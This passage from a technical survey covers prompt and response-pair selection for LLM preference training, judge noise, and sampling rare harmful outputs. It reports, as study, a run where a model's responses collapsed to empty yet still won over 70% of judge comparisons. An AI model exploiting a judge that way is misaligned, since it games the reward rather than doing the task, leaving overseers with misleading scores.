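In their experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar gave length-adjusted win rates 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half. With existing preference labels, training on the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for training on all the prompts. These experiments used a fixed dataset, but PVar could also be useful online when a cheap reward model is available. The trainer could score five responses to each candidate prompt with the reward model and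 send only the prompts with high PVar to an expensive judge.

### Mistaking judge noise for a learning signal

All these methods, apart from L2RR's check against held-out data, prioritize prompts whose rewards vary. With a noisy judge, rewards vary even when the responses are equally good. In the extreme case, a judge that passes or fails responses at random gives every prompt a success rate of 50%, which VIP and TSC treat as ideal.

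Judges with graded scores cause the same confusion. Suppose two prompts have the following variances.

| | Response variance | Judge noise | Observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Prompt B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Prompt A has the higher observed variance, although the real variance between responses is six times as large for prompt B. A method that chooses prompts by their reward spread would pick A. Nguyen and colleagues describe an extension of VIP to graded rewards that uses the observed variance in the same way, and they leave noisy rewards to future work. With 20 responses to share, the extension would give 11 to A and 9 to B. If it used only the variance between responses, it would give 6 to A and 14 to B.

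The split of 11 and 9 is correct for VIP's goal. Judge noise adds variance to the update, so the noisier prompt needs more responses if both prompts must stay in the batch with equal weight. But more than half the calls then go to a prompt from which the model can learn little. The trainer would do better to replace prompt A or find a judge that scores it more consistently.

Calling the judge twice on a few responses separates the two kinds of variance. The noise in one call is independent of the noise in the other, so the covariance between the first and second scores is an estimate of the response variance alone. For prompt A, each set of scores has a variance of 0.40 and their covariance is 0.04, which is a correlation of only 0.10. For prompt B, the correlation is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. (If the judge runs at temperature zero, the second call has to vary the wording or the order, as in the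 pilot.)

Eight responses are too few to estimate noise for a single prompt. If the scores are roughly normal, each prompt's covariance has a standard error of about 0.15, and the two covariances differ by 0.21. Pooling ten prompts of each kind would reduce the error to about 0.05 but would take 80 extra calls per kind. The trainer should therefore estimate noise for whole classes of prompts, such as TSC's bins or topics like medicine and law.

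Methods that try to break ties have a related problem. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 2% of bad responses, and the model never gives a good response to some prompt. The chance that the judge passes at least one response is 28% with 16 responses and 48% with 32. AdaRoll-GRPO keeps adding responses to such a prompt, so it is likely to reward a judge error. Judging the first passing response again before using it would catch most random errors of this kind.

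### Restoring the original mix of prompts

Training on a uniform sample of prompts improves the average reward over the whole prompt set. If the trainer instead draws prompt $i$ with probability $q_i$, the expected update becomes $\sum_i q_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is that prompt's expected gradient. Training then improves an average weighted towards the prompts drawn more often.

Giving a prompt a larger group doesn't have this effect as long as the program averages within each group before averaging over prompts. If it averages over all the responses in the batch at once, a prompt with 15 responses counts three times as much as a prompt with 5.

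DAPO's discarding of ties also leaves the objective nearly unchanged. Since tied groups add nothing to the update, replacing them makes the expected update larger but doesn't change its direction. TSC avoids DAPO's wasted judge calls by predicting the ties, but it changes the objective. In the mathematics experiment, TSC hardly ever used the problems that the untrained model never solved, which made up 34% of the set.

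Survey statisticians correct for unequal sampling with inverse-probability weights. With K prompts in total, the trainer multiplies prompt i's gradient by

$$\frac{1}{K q_i}$$

so that a prompt drawn half as often as under uniform sampling counts twice as much. The expected update is then the same as under uniform sampling, but its variance can be higher or lower.

Suppose the prompt set has two equally large classes, and the trainer draws 80% of prompts from the first class. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first class and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. If gradients in both classes have an average squared length of 1, the weighted gradients have an average squared length of

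$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.8} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.2} = 1.56$$

so the trainer needs about 56% more prompts for the same precision. But if the first class has gradients four times as long, their average squared length is 16, and the weighted figure is 6.25, compared with 8.5 under uniform sampling. The unequal sampling then reduces the variance by about a quarter. The best sampling probabilities are proportional to the typical length of the gradients, which is Neyman allocation again.

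Weights can't correct for prompts that the trainer never draws, and they cause problems when it draws some prompts very rarely. If a third of the prompt set gets 1% of the places in a batch, each of those prompts needs a weight of about 33. Most of their groups may be ties, but an occasional success then has a very large effect on the update. Choosing a fixed share of the batch uniformly at random limits the weights. If that share is a quarter, no weight can be above 4.

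Restoring the original objective isn't always worthwhile. TSC uses no weights and still did better on held-out problems from the original prompt mix, and L2RR changes the mix on purpose. GRPO's division by the standard deviation already gives prompts unequal weight. The weights matter more when a developer has chosen the mix deliberately, for instance by making one prompt in ten about medical safety.

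### Keeping up as the model learns

A prompt that is too hard at the start of training may be useful later, and then become too easy. Old results therefore become less reliable as a guide to its current difficulty, but recent results on any one prompt are scarce. Suppose the success rate on a prompt starts near 50% and rises by 5 percentage points between visits, with eight responses per visit. Averaging the last three visits gives the best prediction of the success rate at the next visit, with a typical error of about 14 points.

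An error of 14 percentage points matters little when the true rate is near 50%. If VIP predicts 36% when the true rate is 50%, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.48 instead of 0.50. But if it predicts 16% when the true rate is 2%, the value is 0.37 instead of 0.14, and the prompt gets more than twice as many extra responses as it should.

In most training runs, a prompt appears fewer than three times. In the TSC runs, the average prompt appeared between 0.03 and 0.21 times, which is why Koyluoglu tracks nine bins instead of thousands of separate prompts. VIP pools information across similar prompts for the same reason, and its predictions over 55 training steps were more accurate than a moving average. AdaRoll-GRPO starts over at every step to avoid old information, but it must then use responses to relearn what earlier steps had shown.

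TSC slowly increases the uncertainty of any bin it hasn't used so that it eventually tries the bin again, but this takes a long time with the published settings. If a bin's first four groups are all tied, its estimated spread falls to 0.14. If the best bin has a spread of 0.45, the neglected bin still has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a draw after 250 steps without use. Prompts also stay in their original bins as the model improves. This may be why the share of tied groups rose from 10.7% to 14.2% when Koyluoglu extended training to 1,000 steps. Reserving some of the batch for random prompts would help here too, by continuing to provide results from every bin.

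Judge noise becomes a larger share of the observed variance if the model's responses become more alike. If the response variance on prompt B fell from 0.25 to 0.05 while the noise variance stayed at 0.05, noise would go from a sixth of the observed variance to half. A trainer can track the noise share by judging one response in twenty a second time throughout training. This adds about 13 calls to a step with 256 responses. After 50 steps, the trainer has about 640 pairs of scores, enough to estimate the average noise variance to within about 6%.

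## Choosing which response pairs to label

When a judge compares two responses at a time, the trainer has to decide which two. A group of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With eight responses per prompt, showing all 28 pairs to the judge in both orders would take 1,792 calls for a step with 32 prompts, while labelling one pair per prompt takes only 64. (A judge that scores responses separately mostly avoids the problem, since eight scores put all 28 pairs in order.)

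OCBA would use these calls to find the best response. But in online DPO, the goal is to label the pairs that improve the model most, and these may not include the best response. Researchers have proposed several rules for finding such pairs. Some contradict each other, and it's unclear how often any of them beats random selection.

### Four kinds of rule

One idea is to label the pairs the model is least sure about. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, measure uncertainty with the implicit reward margin $\rho$, which is $\beta$ times the bracket in the DPO loss, with two unlabelled responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ in place of $y^+$ and $y^-$. A large positive $\rho$ means that training has already taught the model to favour $y_1$ over $y_2$. Their rule is to calculate $\rho$ for all 28 pairs and label the pair with the smallest absolute value. Choosing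 the pair this way takes no judge calls. But if training starts from the reference model, every margin is zero at first, so the rule can't distinguish between the pairs.

Another idea is to label pairs that probably differ a lot in quality. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, train 20 small networks to predict rewards. The average prediction for response j is $r_j$, and the disagreement between the networks, $s_j$, measures how uncertain that prediction is. Their rule DeltaUCB picks the pair j and k with the largest value of

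$$(r_j + b\,s_j) - (r_k - b\,s_k)$$

where b is a constant. This is the largest quality gap that is still plausible.

Suppose the plausible rewards are 6 to 8 for response A, 3 to 9 for B and 1 to 3 for C. DeltaUCB picks B and C, whose rewards could differ by as much as 8. InfoMax, an older rule, picks the pair whose winner is hardest to predict, which here is A and B.

A third kind of rule, used in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, selects pairs for variety and ignores quality. One simple way to score a pair is to add the two responses' average similarities to the rest of the group, then subtract their similarity to each other. Suppose five of eight responses to a medical question recommend rest and three recommend a scan, with a similarity of 0.9 between responses that give the same advice and 0.2 between those that give different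 advice. A pair with one response of each kind scores 0.8, two "rest" responses score 0.3, and two "scan" responses score −0.1. If the highest-scoring pair is chosen, the judge compares the two kinds of advice instead of two wordings of the same advice.

The last kind of rule looks for the label that would most reduce the uncertainty in a reward model. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use the reward implied by the language model itself. Let $\phi$ be the difference between the gradients of this reward for the two responses, and let V be the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all pairs labelled so far, plus a small constant on the diagonal. ActiveDPO labels the pair with the largest

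$$\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi$$

and then updates V before choosing the next pair.

Suppose V is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, because earlier labels mostly concerned the first direction. A pair with $\phi = (1, 0)$ scores 0.1, while one with $\phi = (0, 1)$ scores 1. After the trainer labels the second pair, another pair with the same $\phi$ scores only 0.5. Statisticians call this approach D-optimal design, because labelling a pair multiplies the determinant of V by $1 + \phi^\top V^{-1}\phi$, and a larger determinant means less overall uncertainty about the parameters.

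In the usual statistical model of preferences, the information in a label is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.05 at p = 0.95. ActiveDPO leaves it out. The factor helps explain why the rules conflict. Responses that differ a lot in quality tend to have a large $\phi$, but p(1 − p) is small for them because the winner is easy to predict.

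### Small margins or large gaps

Yang and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B after one round of offline DPO and sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 new instructions. The reward model PairRM supplied the labels. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins gave better models than choosing at random, and choosing the largest margins gave worse ones. This held both when picking one pair per instruction and when picking a subset of the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse. Over three more rounds of training, the small-margin rule kept improving the model, while random choice eventually made it worse.

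They also tried dividing the labels unevenly among the three rounds. GPT-4 preferred the final model's responses to its own reference responses 13.5% of the time when most labels came early, 13.1% when the rounds were equal, and 12.1% when most came late. With 805 test questions, these differences are about the size of the sampling error.

Melikidze and colleagues found the opposite pattern. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they generated responses from 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. They then used each rule to choose one pair per prompt, had a large Qwen model judge it, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results with DPO. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table shows the judge's average scores out of 5 and the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

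| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax (hardest to predict) | 3.67 | 3.16 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two good responses) | 4.86 | 4.58 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS (one good, one bad) | 4.75 | 1.97 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Judge all 30, take best and worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | +11.1 | +31.8 |

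DRTS draws a random plausible reward for each response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs gave a better model than 60,000 random pairs.

The true gains are probably somewhat smaller than those in the table. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the settings of the active rules on the same benchmarks, while random choice had no settings to tune. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain on the four benchmarks was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random choice. But the reward models improved by only 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, about the same as with random pairs. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice on the four benchmarks comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI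 judge compares chat responses.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used DPO and measured how well a trained model responds to instructions, so neither the update rule nor the aim explains their disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues also tried two related training methods, and choosing pairs with large gaps still worked well, although random choice did nearly as well when there were many labels.

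The annotator may explain part of it. PairRM is a fixed reward model, so Yang and colleagues' labels had little or no judge noise. A noisy judge is more likely to mislabel close pairs. In the invented pilot, one judge call had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the judge scores each response once, it ranks a pair wrongly 37% of the time when the responses differ by 2 points, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 15.

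The most important difference is probably what each study means by a gap. Melikidze and colleagues estimate the difference in quality between two responses. Yang and colleagues measure how strongly the model already favours one of them, which can be a poor guide to quality. In their experiment, the model's preferred response matched PairRM's in 55% of the pairs chosen for small margins and in only 63% of those chosen for large ones. Two responses with a small margin can therefore differ greatly in quality, and such a pair may be ideal for training.

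The model's own margin matters because it determines each pair's weight in the DPO gradient. The weight is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(-\rho)$, with $\rho$ now measured in favour of the response the judge preferred. At a margin of zero, the weight is 0.5. At a margin of 4, it is 0.02 if the judge agrees with the model and 0.98 if the judge disagrees. If the judge agrees 98% of the time at that margin, the average weight is about 0.04, so most labels add little to the gradient. If the judge agrees only 63% of the time, the average weight is 0.37.

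Large margins can therefore be useful early in training, when the model is often confidently wrong, and become less useful as it improves. Lin and colleagues give the same explanation for their results on Llama-2, where an earlier method that favours large implicit margins did well in the first round but later fell behind random choice. This explanation can't fully account for Yang and colleagues' result, because at 63% agreement their large-margin pairs should still have had a fair amount of weight. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to pairs it was already confident about.

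*ActiveUltraFeedback* draws its responses from thirty models of very different sizes, which produce much larger quality gaps than repeated samples from one model. Its gains may therefore not carry over fully to online training.

### Choosing the rejected response from many samples

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from the model being trained and scored them all with a reward model. When they used the usual method of training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 didn't reliably improve the model and sometimes made it worse.

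They then trained models on pairs from different parts of the score distribution. The preferred response was always the best of 200, and the rejected response was either the worst or the one whose score was closest to a given number of standard deviations (SD) from the prompt's average. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
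|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 SD below average | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 SD below average | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Average | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 SD above average | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 SD above average | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

Rejected responses that scored two standard deviations below average worked best for all four models, although for the Llama models, scores from there up to the average worked nearly as well. Pairs of two excellent responses were by far the worst. These results support the idea that real quality gaps help even when all the responses come from the model in training, as long as the rejected response isn't extremely bad. Training on the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

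For larger samples, they recommend preferring the best of all the responses and rejecting the worst of five. If the scores are roughly normal, the worst of five is about 1.2 standard deviations below average, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. A trainer with only eight responses can reject the worst of them, since it will usually be only about 1.4 below.

This method improves the pairs but doesn't reduce the amount of judging, because the reward model scores all 200 responses first. It's practical only if the reward model takes little compute to run, perhaps selecting pairs for a judge that takes more.

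### How random choice compares

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of active selection in online DPO. It compares random choice with a rule called active preference learning (APL), which first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward margins for labeling. Both methods had the same number of labels and training steps.

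They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. After 625 steps, they measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and how much average accuracy changed on seven standard tests of general ability. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

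Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of the combinations.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
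| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

A high win rate didn't always mean a better model. With DeBERTa as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B won nearly every harmlessness comparison after training on random pairs, but its general accuracy fell by 5.3 points. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, but the win rate was above 70%.

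Oh and colleagues see more stable training for Gemma-2B on harmlessness as one possible benefit of APL. With the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, random choice lowered the model's average accuracy by 10 to 12 points, while APL left it almost unchanged. The losses varied so much between seeds that probably only one run in three collapsed with each judge, losing about 30 points.

The full results make this benefit less certain. Losses of this size appear in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with APL, including Gemma-2B on general instructions. If each reflects one collapsed run, then six of 81 runs collapsed with random choice and three of 81 with APL, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

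APL also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of selection, labelling and training (181 seconds instead of 9 on an H200 GPU). If each cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size in these runs, the extra time is about 2.7 GPU-seconds per pair. At $3 per GPU-hour, that adds about 0.2 cents per pair, which is a lot compared with the cost of running a small reward model but little compared with two judge calls at one cent each. With an expensive judge, APL's results are therefore a stronger argument against it than its running time.

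Oh and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters and only one active method, which picks pairs with large implicit margins. Yang and colleagues also found this method worse than random choice. At the first step it has no margins to compare, because training starts from the reference model. The results are strong evidence against this method but provide little evidence about methods based on diversity or predicted quality gaps.

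### Studies in which active selection did better

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on long answers to questions, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and labelled 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs. ActiveDPO generally gave higher average rewards than random selection and two other active methods.

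This labelling budget is much smaller than the one in Oh and colleagues' experiments, and careful selection may matter more when labels are scarce. But the same reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so the higher rewards could partly reflect the kind of overfitting that Oh and colleagues observed. Lin and colleagues note that the methods tend to perform more similarly with larger models and with very noisy data.

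ActiveDPO needs a lot of computation for each label. It calculates gradients for 3,000 responses to choose 50 pairs, while training on those pairs for four epochs requires only 400 response gradients. Lin and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because human labels usually cost far more than computation, but this argument is weaker for an AI judge.

The strongest results for active selection at nearly equal cost come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. Their method, DOTA, chooses prompts before generating any responses, so it avoids paying for candidates that it won't use. It groups the prompts into clusters and learns which clusters produce pairs with a high preference perplexity,

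$$\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)$$

This is high when the model is more likely to write the response the judge rejected. DOTA mostly samples from clusters with a high average but adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely tried.

With 30% of the prompts, DOTA raised Llama-3-8B's average score on objective tests to 42.8%, compared with 39.3% for a random 30% and 42.4% for all the prompts. Two Qwen models scored about 3 points higher with DOTA than with random choice. These results are averages of three runs, and DOTA used only 3% to 7% more computation than random choice. On open-ended tasks, three outside judges (Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1) gave DOTA an average of 61.8% and random choice 57.1%.

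The theory behind DOTA is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues show that if the model stays close to its reference, the DPO gradient is roughly a constant times the gradient of preference perplexity. They conclude that pairs with higher preference perplexity have larger gradients, but a large quantity can have a small gradient.

Preference perplexity also depends heavily on length. If both responses have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a preferred response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100 tokens give a value of 100 because the preferred response is longer. DOTA may therefore favour prompts where the judge prefers long answers.

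In one of the paper's tables, clustering the prompts without DOTA's warm-up stage gives the same accuracy as random choice, to two decimal places, on all three models. The match may be a copying error, and it makes it hard to tell how much the warm-up contributes.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test should give each method the same total budget and count the cost of selection against it. Let $s$ be the cost of choosing a pair, and let $c_g$ and $c_j$ again be the costs of a response and a judge call. If the judge compares each pair in both orders, a random pair costs $2c_g + 2c_j$, while a pair chosen from $n$ responses costs $n c_g + s + 2c_j$.

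Suppose each response costs 1 unit, selecting a pair from n = 8 responses costs another 4, and labeling a pair takes two judge calls. If a judge call costs 2 units, a random pair costs 6 and a selected pair 16, so the same budget should label about 2.7 times as many random pairs as selected ones. If a judge call costs 100 units, it should label only about 5% more.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generating all 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and selecting pairs took 32. Judging only the selected pairs would take about 40, reducing the total to 672 GPU-hours. Choosing pairs at random would take only about 80, because the two models could be picked before generating anything. Even with a sixth of the prompts, active selection would take about 112. It could still be the better choice, since it produced a better model, but with a judge this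 fast it wouldn't save any GPU-hours.

The test also needs enough seeds to separate a real gain from chance. Across Oh and colleagues' results, the median standard deviation of the win rate between seeds was 2.7 points. With three seeds per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be luck. Detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time would take about 13 seeds per method. Researchers should report each run separately, because an average can hide a collapsed run. If they tune the active method, they should put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for random choice, then compare the two on new seeds.

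Finally, the evaluator should be different from the judge that supplied the labels. A second AI judge helps, but it may make some of the same errors as the first, so the evaluation should include human labels on at least a sample of responses. Tests of general ability and a check of response length take little extra work, and either would have detected the model that won 70% of its comparisons with empty responses.

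## Keeping rare harmful behaviour in the sample

Choosing better pairs doesn't help if none of the responses show the behaviour that the trainer most wants to remove. If 1% of responses to a prompt are harmful, a sample of eight has only a 7.7% chance of including a harmful one, and a sample of 64 has a 47% chance. For a behaviour that occurs at rate q, it takes about 3/q responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it, $(1-q)^{3/q}$, is roughly $e^{-3}$, or 5%. This is about 300 responses at a rate of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

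If none of n responses is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a training step with no harmful responses out of 256 is compatible with a harm rate of 1.2%. Measuring the rate takes more responses than detecting harmful behaviour. To estimate a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, the trainer needs about 2,500 responses.

When only a few prompts cause harm, spreading the judge calls over many prompts works better. Suppose one prompt in a hundred draws a harmful response half the time and the others never do. With 640 judge calls, sampling one response to each of 640 prompts finds at least one harmful response 96% of the time. Sampling 64 responses to each of ten prompts does so only 10% of the time, because the ten prompts usually don't include one of the harmful kind. The trainer would then sample a full group of training responses for any prompt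 that produced harm.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 openly harmful requests. For each request, they generated one answer by always picking the most likely token and 10,000 more by random sampling. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful response.

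| Model | Single answer | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, the larger Llama model responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

An AI judge decided which responses were harmful. At this scale, wrongly flagging one harmless response in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of the requests look harmful. The Olmo result rules out an error rate that high on Olmo's responses, at least if the errors were spread evenly over requests, but the rate could be higher on other models.

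### How variance-based allocation starves risky prompts

Neyman allocation and similar rules rely on variance estimates, which are very inaccurate for rare events. For example, if the judge labels each response harmful or harmless and the pilot has four responses per prompt, a prompt with a 1% harm rate yields four harmless responses 96% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, so the prompt gets no more judge calls and the estimate never changes. VIP's minimum of three responses per prompt does little to prevent this, since at the same harm rate all three are harmless 97% of the time.

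In the other 4% of cases, usually one of the four responses is harmful. The prompt's standard deviation is then estimated at 0.43 instead of the true 0.10, so the prompt gets far too many calls. The two errors don't cancel. If the trainer stops after four harmless responses and otherwise judges 96 more, the average measured harm rate over many such prompts is 0.08% instead of 1%.

### Floors, priors and upper bounds

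The simplest remedy is to judge a minimum number of responses from each class of prompts. Judging 300 responses for every prompt would use up the budget, but 300 for each of 20 classes is feasible because it takes 6,000 judge calls, about as many as 23 steps of 256 responses.

The floor should grow with the budget. *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) proves that if OCBA starts with a constant number of samples per option, its chance of a wrong choice falls at most polynomially as the budget grows, because early estimation errors persist. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) combines a Neyman-type rule with a minimum of

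$$m_0 + \alpha\sqrt{t}$$

samples per option after t samples in total. With ten classes, $m_0 = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, each class has at least 9 calls after the first 100, which is nearly the whole budget. After 10,000 calls the minimum is 54 per class, or about 5% of the budget altogether. But 54 calls still miss a 1% harm rate 58% of the time, so rare harm needs a larger $\alpha$.

A prior belief can also keep the estimated variance above zero. With the same prior as AdaRoll-GRPO, the estimated harm rate after m harmless responses is 1/(m + 2). This is 17% after four responses and 1% after 98.

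*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) adds a prior to Neyman allocation and chooses classes by Thompson sampling, as TSC does with its bins. For each class, it draws a random plausible variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ and calculates how much one more call would reduce the total variance if that draw were correct. For a class with weight $w$ and $n$ calls so far, the reduction is $w^2\tilde\sigma^2/[n(n+1)]$, and the class with the largest reduction gets the next call. A class with few calls can therefore be chosen even if all its verdicts agree.

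On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the method's squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation and within about 8% of the best possible. Rules that relied on the pilot's variance estimates could do more than ten times worse when the pilot was small. Avoiding that failure matters more than the modest gain over equal allocation.

However, the method's model of plausible variances assumes normally distributed scores, and the choice of prior matters a great deal when harms are rare. Suppose the prior counts as two observations with a variance of 0.01. After 98 harmless responses, the typical plausible variance corresponds to a harm rate of 0.02%, a fiftieth of the 1% from the simple prior above. An overconfident prior can therefore leave a class with almost as few annotations as having no prior would.

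Upper confidence bounds work if they add a margin to the estimated standard deviation instead of multiplying the estimate, as ROBIN-HOOD does. MC-UCB, an older algorithm that *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012) describes, gives the next call to the class with the largest

$$\frac{w_k}{n_k}\left(\hat\sigma_k + \frac{A}{\sqrt{n_k}}\right)$$

The published formula makes A very large, over 16 for 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts in two classes with a 5% chance of error. As with Est-IVWE, the margin then outweighs the data, and the number of calls for each class is nearly proportional to $w_k^{2/3}$. Small classes get a larger share of calls than of traffic, but the allocation doesn't adapt much to the verdicts. According to *Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration* (2013), the extra error from not knowing the standard deviations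 shrinks as $n^{-4/3}$, faster than the $1/n$ of the main error, so this caution matters less with a large budget.

### Dividing calls by risk class

In survey statistics, stratification means dividing a population into classes and sampling each one separately. Suppose sensitive prompts make up 1% of traffic and lead to harmful responses 10% of the time, while ordinary prompts do so 0.1% of the time. The overall harm rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. About half of the harmful responses come from ordinary prompts, so the trainer can't ignore those prompts.

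The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.032. Multiplying them by the traffic shares gives 0.0030 and 0.0313, so Neyman allocation assigns the sensitive class 0.0030/0.0343, or about 9%, of the calls. The table compares three ways to divide 10,000 calls.

| Split | Calls on sensitive prompts | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, sensitive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 100 | 0.043 points | 3.0 points |
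| Neyman | 875 | 0.034 points | 1.0 point |
| Equal | 5,000 | 0.044 points | 0.4 points |

Neyman allocation estimates the overall harm rate with 38% less variance than the proportional split. The harm rates used for planning don't have to be accurate. If sensitive prompts led to harmful responses 3% of the time, the original Neyman split would have only 2% more variance than the best split.

Some harms are much worse than others, and severity multiplies the standard deviation. If a harmful response to a sensitive prompt counts ten times as much as one to an ordinary prompt, the sensitive class should get 49% of the calls instead of 9%. The variance of the severity-weighted total is then 96% lower than with a proportional split, so stratification is most valuable when the worst harms are concentrated in a small class. (To estimate the rate in real traffic, the trainer still has to weight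 each class's result by its share of traffic.)

### Training for the worst class

Group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO) reduces the loss of the worst-performing group of prompts instead of the average loss. A common version gives group b a weight proportional to $e^{\eta L_b}$, where $L_b$ is the group's average loss and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights favour the worst group. If the loss is the harm rate and $\eta$ is 10, the sensitive class above gets 73% of the weight, although it makes up 1% of traffic.

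Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply this to mathematics in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They group problems by how often at least one of eight recent responses was correct. Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages of responses in groups with a high loss. Rollout-GDRO instead varies the number of responses per prompt around an average of four, aiming to give more to groups with noisier gradients. Both have a kind of floor, since Rollout-GDRO sets a minimum number of responses and Prompt-GDRO limits its scores so that no weight reaches zero.

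A 4-billion-parameter model solved 56.3% of test problems at least once in eight attempts when trained with GRPO, compared with 63.7% with Prompt-GDRO and 62.3% with Rollout-GDRO. In a smaller test of Prompt-GDRO, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. The main results come from each run's best checkpoint, which may overstate the performance of all the methods. The experiments didn't measure harm.

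Grouping prompts by success rate would be a mistake in safety training. A prompt with a 1% harm rate would nearly always pass, so it would be grouped with the easiest prompts and get the least attention. Extra weight also does nothing for a prompt whose sampled responses all get the same score. The trainer should group prompts by topic or severity instead, and sample enough responses in each group to find some harmful ones.

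### Sampling from a less safe model

Another approach is to make harmful responses more common in the sample. Importance sampling draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often, and then corrects for the difference. If $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated harm rate from k responses is

$$\hat q = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{prop}}(y_i|x)}\,h(y_i)$$

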